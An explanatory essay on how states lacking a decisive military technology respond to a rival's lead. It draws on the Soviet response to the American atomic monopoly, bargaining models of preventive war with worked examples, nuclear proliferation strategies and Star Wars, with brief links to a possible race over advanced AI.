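# How states that lack a decisive military technology respond during a capability race

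## The trailing state's problem and the range of its responses

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each, three days apart. No other state had such a weapon. The Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, but its bomb project was far behind the American one. Nobody in Washington or Moscow knew how long the American monopoly would last. It ended four years later, with the first Soviet test in August 1949. Soviet conduct in those years is the best-known example of how a state responds when another state has, or is about to have, a technology that could settle a war between them.

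A decisive technology is one that people believe will let its holder win a war or dictate terms. Governments usually have to judge whether it really will before there is much evidence. A capability race is a competition between states to build such a technology first, or to build more of it. The leading state has the technology or is closest to it, and the trailing state is behind. A nuclear monopoly is a dispute in which only one side has nuclear weapons. The term also refers to the American position from 1945 to 1949, but monopolies in the wider sense have continued since then. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) examines why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. It covers the Soviet Union up to the Berlin blockade of 1948, China against the United States in the 1950s, Egypt against Israel in 1969–70 and 1973, and Iraq against the United States under Saddam Hussein. This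 record has drawn new interest because some analysts expect advanced AI to be a decisive technology too.

Preventive action is force or sabotage meant to stop a future shift in power, that is, a change in who would win a war. Pre-emptive action answers an attack that the defender thinks is imminent. For example, a government acts preventively if it bombs a half-built reactor, and pre-emptively if it bombs an airfield where enemy aircraft are fuelling for a raid. In the reactor case, the government can point only to a forecast, not to something happening now.

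A trailing state's leaders must rely mostly on forecasts of how much the technology is worth, how long the gap will last, and what the leading state will do with its advantage in the meantime. These forecasts depend on one another. Waiting does little harm if the gap will close in two years. If the gap will widen, a bargain now may be the best the trailing state can get, but the leading state, which is about to grow stronger, cannot commit itself to not asking for more later. Theorists of war call this the commitment problem.

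### How decisive was the American bomb?

The early American nuclear arsenal is a good reason to treat a technology's decisiveness as a matter of degree. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, though the Department warned that it might revise these figures. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives higher counts of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years. On either count, the stockpile was tiny compared with its 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads, a figure given in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

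The weapons were also weak by later standards. In 1949, all 170 had a combined yield of 4.19 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The experimental hydrogen device that the United States set off in the Pacific in November 1952 released 10.4 megatons on its own, according to the official history *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983).

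Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes how doubtful it was that the United States could deliver its early atomic bombs. Until 1948 only the B-29 bomber could carry them, and most B-29s lacked the necessary equipment. From 1946 to mid-1948 about 30 to 35 aircraft were equipped, all in one bomb group at Roswell, New Mexico. They would have had to move to bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble a single weapon. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare two bombs per day, so preparing all fifty bombs the United States had that year would have taken twenty-five days.

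When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. Over 303 runs, the circular error probable (the radius within which half the bombs fall) was 10,100 feet, about three kilometres, too far off for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target. Better aircraft had begun to enter service that June, but in small numbers and with inexperienced crews. The sixty B-29s that the United States sent to Britain in July, as a rather weak nuclear signal during the Berlin blockade, could not carry atomic bombs.

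American officials knew they had few atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took charge of the weapons programme in January 1947, warned President Truman that the stockpile did not meet the country's security needs. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 then allowed the Commission to double the stockpile, as Anders and colleagues recount. A year later the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted far more bombs than the plants could produce.

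The Soviet Union had the advantage on the ground. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014), a set of university lecture notes, reports that the Red Army shrank from 12 million in 1945 to a little over 3 million in 1947, while American forces fell from 10 million to about 1.5 million. But the Americans had gone home across an ocean. By Avey's figures, the United States had about 114,550 soldiers and airmen in Germany in 1948, and their main fighting strength was two divisions' worth of troops on occupation duty. The British estimated in March 1949 that all the Western forces together could oppose a Soviet attack with about ten divisions and some brigades. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe outside its borders and another 135 to 140 at home.

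Division counts can overstate Soviet strength. In 1948, American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, and a Soviet mechanised division at two-thirds that of an American armoured division. But even at half value, the Soviet divisions already in Eastern Europe had more combat power than the forces the West could muster, and the Soviets had reinforcements behind them.

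This is why American planners expected to lose most of continental Europe at the start of a war, despite their monopoly on atomic weapons. NSC 20/4, the National Security Council's general policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. In other analyses, the estimate was two months. Avey accepts that some of these estimates overstated Soviet capabilities, but holds that the forces then available still could not have defended Western Europe.

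Given the balance of forces, the war plans called for Allied troops to withdraw to Britain and the area around Cairo and Suez, perhaps keeping a foothold in Italy or Spain. Bombers would then begin an atomic campaign against Soviet military and industrial targets, which would be slow because there were few bombs and aircraft. The planners did not count on bombing alone to defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the United States would mobilise a large new army, as it had after 1941, to retake Europe or threaten Russia directly. The bomb was central to how the planners hoped to win the war, but it could do almost nothing to prevent the initial defeat.

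The American atomic arsenal of 1948 could hardly have stopped the Red Army short of the Channel. It might well have been enough to wreck Soviet cities over a long war, because the Soviet Union could not reach the American plants to stop them from making more bombs. Stalin seems to have understood both points. He took the small size of the arsenal as a reason to think that the United States would not attack without warning, since atomic bombs alone could not win. But he remained anxious to avoid a war that might start for some other reason, in which he expected the Americans to use whatever they had.

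### The responses

What follows sorts the things that trailing states do into five groups.

| Response | What the state hopes for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up, offset or bluff | To close the gap, cancel it with a different or cheaper weapon, or hide how much it hurts | Stalin orders a crash bomb programme in 1945 and belittles the bomb in public |
| Conventional counterweight and limited war | To threaten something the leading state values, or to fight for an aim too small to provoke use of the weapon | Egypt attacks Israeli forces in the Sinai in 1973 and lets Israel know that it will not advance far |
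| Compensation | Territory, bases or influence to make up for the gap | The Soviet Union asks for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945 |
| Bargaining, an ally's protection or acceptance | To limit the damage by a deal, a protector or patience | The Soviet Union gives way over Italy and signs the peace treaty of February 1947 |
| Preventive action | To stop the shift in power before it happens | Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 |

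Stalin's demand for a zone in Japan is an uncertain example of compensation. He told Truman that Russian public opinion would take offence if Soviet troops had no zone there, and he did not mention the bomb. States have wanted territory for many reasons, so a demand counts as compensation only if something ties it to the capability gap. Osirak is an imperfect example of a strike by a trailing state, because the attacker was ahead. A trailing state may face an opponent that already has the weapon, which makes a strike much riskier. Avey's theoretical chapter, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, predicts that a non-nuclear state will avoid attacking its opponent's arsenal even in wartime, because it is unlikely to destroy every weapon at once and an owner who fears losing them has a reason to use them.

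Governments combine these responses. Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union built its bomb, improved its interceptors, radars and anti-aircraft guns, campaigned abroad to make atomic weapons illegitimate, and put pressure on the West in Berlin, then backed down when that pressure failed. Avey explains such combinations by arguing that a nuclear strike benefits the leading state only if it achieves what conventional weapons cannot, and that it also ruins territory, frightens allies, invites outside intervention, and encourages other states to get the bomb. The trailing state can make a strike less attractive by keeping its own threat small and by making the consequences worse for the leading state. Egypt did this in 1973. It limited its war aims and also kept the United States informed, partly because Washington might restrain Israel and partly because Egypt needed American help to get what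 it wanted from the war.

The responses can also conflict. A government that wants to look unafraid will find it awkward to make concessions. The historian David Holloway thinks, and Avey agrees, that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak. A strong army gives the trailing state something to bargain with, but it also makes that state more dangerous to the leading state and so makes a nuclear strike more tempting. Avey concludes that, under a nuclear monopoly, conventionally strong states have to behave more cautiously than weak ones.

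### Two traps in reading the record

The cases historians know best are crises, which occur only when somebody resists. Petrovics, in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Avey's book, repeats Avey's finding that wars in which only one side has nuclear weapons are about as common as wars in which neither side has them. This doesn't show that nuclear weapons do little to deter the states that lack them, because a list of wars leaves out the grievances those states chose not to fight over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trailing states have a hundred serious grievances against nuclear-armed rivals, let ninety go and fight over ten. The list will contain only the ten. To know how often the weapon deterred anyone, we would also need the other ninety, and most of those left little trace.

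Avey deliberately starts from disputes that already exist. Mehta, who introduces the roundtable, objects that the reason for entering a dispute may shape how it unfolds. For example, a leader who picks a quarrel to win support at home may run different risks from one who feels cornered. Petrovics adds that the nuclear power is the United States in all of Avey's cases but one, where it is Israel, a close American partner. If Americans have been unusually reluctant to use nuclear weapons, or unusually bad at deterring others, the pattern may not hold for other leading states.

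Historians have found cases of quiet acceptance. In the first years after the Second World War, Stalin held back the French and Italian Communists and gave little support to the Greek ones. But the Soviet economy was struggling, American industry was far larger, and Stalin had reason to avoid a war with the West whatever weapons it had, so his restraint can't simply be attributed to the atomic bomb. Crediting every retreat to the leading state's technology would be as bad a mistake as ignoring the retreats.

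Leaders' public statements can also mislead. In a widely publicised interview in September 1946, Stalin said that atomic bombs were "meant to frighten those with weak nerves" and could not decide a war. In private he called the bomb a "powerful thing", and in 1950 he worried that even a few could destroy Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet diplomat and later foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff feared what the United States could do to Soviet cities once it had ten or fifteen bombs, a number it reached in 1947 by the official count. Stalin's public scorn was a policy, since American officials might be slower to threaten with the bomb if they believed that it frightened nobody.

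Private statements are better evidence than public ones, but they also have limits. Gromyko's account is a recollection, and much of what we have from Soviet leaders in these years comes from talks with American diplomats, whom they had good reason to try to influence. Although the general fear of the bomb is well attested, Avey found little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a possible nuclear response when making decisions over Berlin. He infers that they did from their general views and cautious behavior.

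## Why an expected shift in power can make a state act early

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so in principle both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce. The bargaining account of war asks why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal. Its standard version comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which describes two states dividing $100, each of which would lose $20 by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, war is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Many splits would give each state more than $30, and both would prefer any of these to war.

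One reason two states may still fight is that they disagree about who would win. Each side has military secrets and a motive to bluff. If both are certain of victory, war looks worth $80 to each, so no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a much improved army, but it could not convince the Russians of its strength without revealing how it planned to win.

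A rising state's inability to bind itself, known as the commitment problem, can cause a war even when neither side has secrets and both agree on who would win today and in five years. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that secrets alone explain some wars badly. For example, Britain was very unsure what Hitler wanted in the 1930s, but it went to war after learning enough to conclude that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

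### The condition for an early war

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever, such as the annual revenue of a province. One state is about to weaken. It would win a war this period with probability p1, but its chance of winning falls to p2 from the next period onwards. War permanently destroys a share d of the prize, and the winner takes the rest. Both states discount the future by a factor δ, so 1 received next period is worth δ now. A prize of 1 in every period is then worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10 if δ is 0.9.

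If the weakening state fights today, it can expect

p1(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If it waits, its rival will be stronger tomorrow. Assume that the rival then makes the offers. It has no reason to give more than it takes to prevent a war, so it will offer the weakening state exactly what fighting would be worth by then:

p2(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

The rival would like to reach tomorrow safely, so it may be generous today. But it cannot give away more than the whole of today's prize, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

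1 + δ·p2(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

The weakening state fights if war today is worth more than that. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the condition

(p1 − δ·p2)(1 − d) > 1 − δ.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two sides start out equal, so p1 is 0.5. If the weakening state's chance of winning will drop to 0.3 and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the left side of the inequality is 0.184 and the right side is 0.1, so the state fights. War today is worth a total of 4 to it, while waiting is worth at most 3.16. Dividing the left side by the right gives the share of today's prize that the rival would have to hand over to make waiting worthwhile. Here that share is 1.84, but the rival can give at most 1.

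Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war today, worth only 4 to each. But by tomorrow the rival's chance of winning will have risen to 0.7, and war will be worth 5.6 to it. It will no longer settle for 5, and there is no court or police force to hold it to an earlier promise to do so.

| Case | Left side (to compare with 0.1) | Share of today's prize needed to buy patience | What the weakening state does |
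|---|---|---|---|
| p2 = 0.3, d = 0.2 | 0.184 | 1.84 | Fights |
| Smaller shift: p2 = 0.45, d = 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.76 | Waits |
| More destructive war: p2 = 0.3, d = 0.6 | 0.092 | 0.92 | Waits |

In the last row, heavy retaliation only just prevents the war, and the rival still has to give up 92 per cent of today's prize.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.3 comes in four steps of 0.05, the left side stays below 0.1 at every step and the weakening state never fights. It ends up just as weak, but at each step the rival can concede enough to make waiting better than fighting. This is why Powell stresses shifts that are both large and rapid, and why people worry more about a technological breakthrough than about a neighbour's steady economic growth. How long the shift lasts also matters. If the rival's advantage disappears after one period, waiting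 is worth 4.24 and the weakening state accepts one bad period. If the advantage lasts for two periods, waiting is worth 3.92 and the state fights.

A weakening state is more likely to attack if it cares more about the future, because waiting means living on worse terms for many periods. With p2 at 0.3 and d at 0.2, it waits if δ is below about 0.79 and fights if δ is above that. This reverses the usual lesson about repeated dealings, in which a long future together gives people a reason to cooperate.

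These results depend on who makes the offers and whether the cost of war is one-off or permanent. Fearon lets the rising state make the offers, as above, but treats the cost of war as a single payment. The weakening state then attacks when δ·p2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², where p1 and p2 are now the *rising* state's chances and c is the weakening state's cost of war. With chances of 0.5 and 0.7 and δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.13. Even if c equals a whole period's prize, the right side is only 0.01, so a one-off cost does little to restrain a patient state. Powell makes the damage permanent, which restrains the state much more, but he also lets the weakening state make the offers, so it can keep everything that peace saves. With that order of offers, the first case in the table no longer leads to war, and the weakening state's chances would have to fall from 0.5 to below about 0.17 before it attacked.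 A trailing state that expects to keep some bargaining power after its rival's breakthrough therefore has much less reason to act early.

Fearon argues that the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. But it would have controlled enough of the oil the United States depended on to have a great deal of leverage over the country. A rival's sincere assurance that it has no plans for war therefore does not remove the weakening state's fear.

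### Being behind and falling behind

A state that trails in technology can be on either side of this bargain. If its rival is close to a breakthrough, it is the weakening side, and the condition above applies to it. If it is about to catch up, it is the rising side and has good reason to wait, avoid provocation and give way on smaller matters until its own weapon is ready. In that case, the leading state is the one that may want to strike.

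Suppose the leader would win a war today with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.5 once the trailing state catches up. With d at 0.2, the left side of the condition is 0.2, compared with 0.184 in the first case. The fall in power is the same size in both cases, but a state that is stronger today gains more by fighting today. Israel had this kind of reason to bomb the Osirak reactor. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think war over advanced AI is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

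A trailing state can also be too weak to act. Even if it expects to have no chance of winning tomorrow (p2 = 0), it fights only when p1(1 − d) is greater than 1 − δ. With the numbers used here, it needs a better than 12.5 per cent chance of winning today, or 25 per cent if war would destroy 60 per cent of the prize. Below that, it does better to take whatever the rival will give it now. A trailing state therefore attacks preventively only in the unusual case where it has a real chance of winning today and expects to lose much of that chance soon.

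After 1945, the growing American nuclear stockpile was weakening the Soviet Union's position, which gave Moscow a reason to fear the next few years. But Moscow also expected to grow stronger once it had its own bomb, so it had a reason to avoid a confrontation until the bomb was ready. Which reason was stronger depended on how soon Soviet leaders expected their bomb and how much they thought additional American bombs would matter.

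In 1914 German leaders saw Russia's army growing and feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to avoid an attack by promising restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. A stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more aggressive policy because Austria would have had to accept it. The expected shift in power made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

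In theory, states can get around the commitment problem. The rising state could give up some of the sources of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial compensation. The weakening state could also remove its own motive for attacking now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. But like its rival, it would struggle to make that commitment credible, because it will prefer to give in when the time comes. Reassurance is easier when the shift itself is in doubt. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that a rival needs less convincing to hold back if it is unsure whether American AI could produce a decisive lead.

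### Programmes a rival cannot see

Now suppose the weakening state doesn't know whether the breakthrough will come, only that it has probability q. The state's chance of winning falls to 0.3 if the breakthrough comes and stays at 0.5 if it doesn't, so its expected chance tomorrow is 0.5 − 0.2q. Substituting this for p2, with d at 0.2, makes the condition for fighting 0.04 + 0.144q > 0.1, which holds when q is above about 42 per cent. A state that fights at that threshold is more likely than not starting a war over a breakthrough that would never have happened.

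The source of a rival's growing power also matters, because a government can choose whether to start a weapons programme but cannot easily stop economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments. In their model, an investment that everyone can see does not lead to war, because a government that knows its programme would provoke a preventive attack will not start the programme. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, concludes that preventive war over an investment requires uncertainty about whether the other side is making it. A state that thinks it can hide its programme may try to finish a weapon before others find out. Its adversaries know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

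Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and a 50 per cent chance that any such programme will succeed. The overall probability of a breakthrough is then 35 per cent, and the government waits. If a new intelligence report raises the first estimate to 90 per cent, the overall probability rises to 45 per cent and the government attacks, even though nothing has changed in the rival's laboratories. In practice, the government would also consider whether it could safely wait longer. If it will still be able to strike next year, with better information, it should demand more certainty before striking now. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe discuss how the spread of weapons can lead to war in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) and *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016).

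Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result depends on a credible threat of attack, which a trailing state often cannot make. In the last row of the table, war destroys 60 per cent of the prize, so the weakening state waits even though it is certain that the breakthrough is coming. A leader with such a rival can build openly. Openness prevents a dangerous programme only when the watching state could strike and would accept the losses from doing so.

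### Why arms races need not end in attack

An older way of thinking about arms races leaves these calculations out. Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, described a race with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two states' levels of armament, then, in the simplest case where the states are alike,

dx/dt = ky − ax + g
dy/dt = kx − ay + g.

In Richardson's equations, each state arms faster the more arms its rival has (k), slows down as its own arms become a burden (a), and has a standing grievance or ambition (g) that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. If a is 1, k is 0.5 and g is 10, both sides settle at an arms level of 20. If k is larger than a, both keep arming without limit. The equations include no forecasts and no option to attack, so the trailing state responds to a rival's buildup by building more itself.

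The security dilemma is one explanation for why states match each other's weapons. One state arms because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or conquest, so it arms too, leaving both less secure. Fearon complains that such accounts are vague about how suspicion and weapons lead to an attack. One possible answer is that some weapons give a large advantage to whoever strikes first. A state that holds back then gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as another sudden shift in power. European leaders seem to have believed strongly in the advantage of striking first in July 1914, but Fearon does not find even them reasoning that one side would always want to attack, whatever diplomatic settlement they reached.

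The two accounts lead to different predictions about a trailing state. In an action-reaction race, it should build up roughly in proportion to the leader. On the bargaining account, it may accept a generous settlement, time an attack to come before the breakthrough, or do nothing visible because it is about to catch up. The remedies also differ. Inspections and gestures of goodwill should help if the problem is that neither side knows what the other wants. They help much less with a commitment problem, because the stronger side will still ask for more even if both sides understand each other perfectly.

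Matching a rival's military capability can become a reason to attack if it goes on long enough. Most bargaining models leave out the cost of arming. Powell includes it and shows that a state may prefer to fight if paying for deterrence indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. This could apply to a trailing state whose economy is much smaller than its rival's.

### Do people behave like this?

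Historians can seldom measure how much weight a leader gave to the future, so it is hard to test the model on real wars. Tingley tested it in a laboratory experiment, published in 2011 as *The Dark Side of the Future*. He paired students anonymously to divide a resource worth one point per period. Player A proposed a division, and player B could accept or reject it. If B rejected it, a lottery gave one of them the resource for the rest of the game, and each lost 0.2 points. B's chance of winning was 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 from then on, so B was the weakening side. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.7 for one group of 36 students and 0.3 for another group of 36. The students played the whole experiment twice and earned a dollar per point.

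According to Fearon's model, players in the longer game should reject every first offer, however generous. In the shorter game, A should offer B 0.73, and B should accept. The second time through, when the students had some practice, they rejected 63 per cent of first offers in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one. That difference is in the predicted direction but is not very strong evidence (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). Offers of 0.7 or more give a better comparison, because under the model players in the shorter game should also reject low offers. Students rejected 61 per cent of these generous offers in the longer game and 35 per cent in the shorter one, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

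A longer future made the weakening players more likely to fight, but they were far from following the model exactly. In the longer game they accepted more than a third of the offers that, under the model, they should always have rejected. In the shorter game the average offer was 0.63 the second time through, well below the model's 0.73. The students also had nobody to answer to, and no lives were at stake in the lottery.

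The model could roughly describe when leaders become willing to fight even if they never do the calculation. But there is evidence that people think about power shifts in ways it leaves out. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley asked members of the public to respond to imagined disputes involving the United States. When the United States was declining, larger shifts increased support for using force, as the theory predicts. Some respondents gave strategic reasons, while others weighed gains against losses or looked for alternatives to force. When the United States was rising, most did not want to exploit its new strength. Earlier public commitments to the existing division of territory also weakened the effect of large shifts, although such promises have no effect in the model. If governments behave the same way, the commitment problem is less severe than the model implies, though a government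 may still be unwilling to rely on the restraint of a rival's public.

Leaders also differ in how far ahead they look. The political scientist Jack Levy treats time horizons and attitudes to risk as two of the main influences on decisions about preventive war. He and Norrin Ripsman note that democratic politicians in particular tend to have short horizons, which makes them less inclined to fight now over a danger years away. A leader's view can also change, as the German chancellor Bismarck's did. He once said that no government would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the time of a war it thought inevitable, but later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". According to Fearon, Levy has also argued that preventive motives alone are rarely enough to cause a war.

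Some of the best evidence against treating leaders as perfect calculators comes from Fearon. If they were, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them think the rival is stronger than they had supposed and lower their own estimate of winning. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, though leaders often revise their view of how *willing* an opponent is to fight. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. On that view, two trailing states could face the same breakthrough with the same odds and costs, and only one of them might attack.

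## Catching up, offsetting and bluffing

Most trailing states never attack. They more often try to build the leader's weapon themselves, find a cheaper weapon that counters it, or hide how far behind they are. The Soviet Union tried all three against the United States during the Cold War. A state that expects to catch up would rather not fight until it has. But catching up takes years, during which the leader can strike, press for concessions or pull further ahead.

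### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet atomic project was small. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee on the Atomic Bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge of it. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin saw the American attack on Japan as an attempt to deny the Soviet Union gains in the Far East and give the United States the upper hand in the peace settlement. Under Beria, the project could take engineers and materials from other industries and use prison labour for mining and construction.

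The Soviet Union had access to stolen American designs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Beria thought the Americans might have planted such reports, so Soviet physicists had to check them. They had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but they copied the American one first because the Americans had already shown that it worked.

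Fuchs could not supply plutonium, so the Soviet Union had to make its own. This required many tons of very pure uranium and graphite, a large reactor, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. Soviet geologists had found little domestic uranium by 1945, and much of the early supply came from stocks that the Red Army had seized in Germany and from mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. A small experimental reactor started up in Moscow in December 1946, but the first production reactor, in the Urals, did not start until June 1948. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, mostly on the design.

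The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war and went through a famine in 1946–47. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* estimates that American output per person was about five times the Soviet figure at the end of the war. The Soviet uranium mines and reactors therefore had to compete with reconstruction for resources, which the American project never had to do.

The Soviet Union's first nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, came twenty months after the target date its government had set in 1946. In 1948 the CIA's best guess had been mid-1953. That mistake may have made the period before the test safer for Moscow, since a leading state that expects its monopoly to last another four years has less reason to exploit it quickly or strike before it ends.

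The Soviet Union remained vulnerable after its first test. According to Holloway, it did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November, or for a third until 28 December. He doubts that the new weapon explains Stalin's decision in January 1950 to support a North Korean attack on the South. Almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership was still telling Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack. When Stalin later explained his change of mind to Kim, he cited the Communist victory in China.

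The United States responded to the Soviet test by speeding up its own arms buildup. In January 1950, Truman announced that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb. NSC 68, a policy paper written that spring, predicted that Moscow would be able to launch a surprise nuclear strike on the United States by 1954 or 1955, and urged a fast expansion of nuclear and conventional forces. The proposal looked unrealistic until the Korean War broke out in June. The defence budget then tripled between 1950 and 1953.

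The Soviet Union kept up fairly well in weapon design. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The Soviet Union fell much further behind in the number of weapons. The American stockpile grew from 369 weapons in 1950 to over 27,000 in 1962, while the Soviet stockpile grew from a handful to about 3,300.

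But a trailing state may not need as many weapons as its rival to deter it. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s the leaders on both sides thought nuclear war unacceptable and knew that the other side did too. Khrushchev recalled coming home from the Geneva summit of July 1955 encouraged that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". If catching up means reaching mutual deterrence, the Soviet Union caught up about ten years after Hiroshima, with a much smaller arsenal.

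China took about as long, with less help than it had expected. Its leaders decided to build a bomb in January 1955. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to provide a sample weapon and technical data, but it broke the promise in June 1959 and recalled its experts the following year. By then Soviet engineers had helped with the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but the Chinese still had to finish the plant and design the weapon themselves. They did so through the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, while American officials discussed attacking their facilities. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

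### Why some states race in secret

The Soviet and Chinese projects are poor models for most countries. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes four ways to pursue a bomb. A state can sprint, building as fast as it can; hide, trying to finish before anyone finds out; shelter behind a powerful patron that tolerates the programme; or hedge, acquiring some of the technology and leaving the decision to build for later.

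Narang later developed the idea in a book, *Seeking the Bomb*. Shaw's (2022) review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out its argument as a sequence of conditions. A state that faces no acute threat will at most hedge. So will a threatened state with a formal guarantee from a great power, as Japan has from the United States, though it will prepare to move quickly if the guarantee fails. A threatened state without a guarantee keeps hedging until its politicians agree that they want the bomb. Once they agree, the state sprints unless outsiders could stop the programme by force or economic pressure. If they could, it needs a patron with more urgent concerns than proliferation, as Pakistan had when the United States wanted its help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A state with no such patron has to hide its programme.

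Narang counts at least 29 countries that have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* lists his sprinters as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea developed their weapons under the protection of a major power. South Africa was the only hider to succeed. Iraq, Libya and Syria were among those that failed, though Syria may have been within weeks of completing its reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. Narang reports that his model gets more than 85 per cent of the historical cases right.

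The hiders' record fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that secret programmes are the ones likely to provoke an attack. A state hides because its rivals could stop it, so those rivals have both the means and a motive to act if they find the programme. Sprinters were secretive too. The Soviet project was extremely secret, and American analysts misjudged its progress by years. Unlike a sprinter, though, a hider often can't survive discovery. Another review of the book, from NDU Press (2024), repeats Narang's point that only major powers can sprint, and that all of them already have the bomb.

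China fits Narang's scheme a little awkwardly. Until 1959 it was counting on Soviet help, which looks more like sheltered pursuit than sprinting, though Narang allows that a state may prefer different strategies at different times. Shaw objects more broadly that the book covers only states that considered getting the bomb, so it cannot explain why most states never considered it.

### Cheap answers to an expensive defence

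In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme for defences that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. If an American first strike destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, even a mediocre defence might stop many of the rest.

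A state facing such a defence can overwhelm it with decoys instead of building its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading state has 1,000 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, and that the trailing state fires 1,000 warheads. About 100 get through. If each warhead travels with one decoy that the defender can't tell from the real thing, the defender has 2,000 objects to stop and only 1,000 interceptors. On average, 500 warheads then face no interceptor and another 50 survive one, so 550 get through. A light decoy costs much less than an interceptor, and the defender would need another 1,000 interceptors to bring the number back down to 100. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, accepted in 1985 that a defence was worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than adding to the offence.

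In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. The Soviet Union first tried to match SDI rather than counter it cheaply, although many of its own experts doubted that the technology would work. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But Soviet defence firms saw SDI as an opportunity to get money for their own projects.

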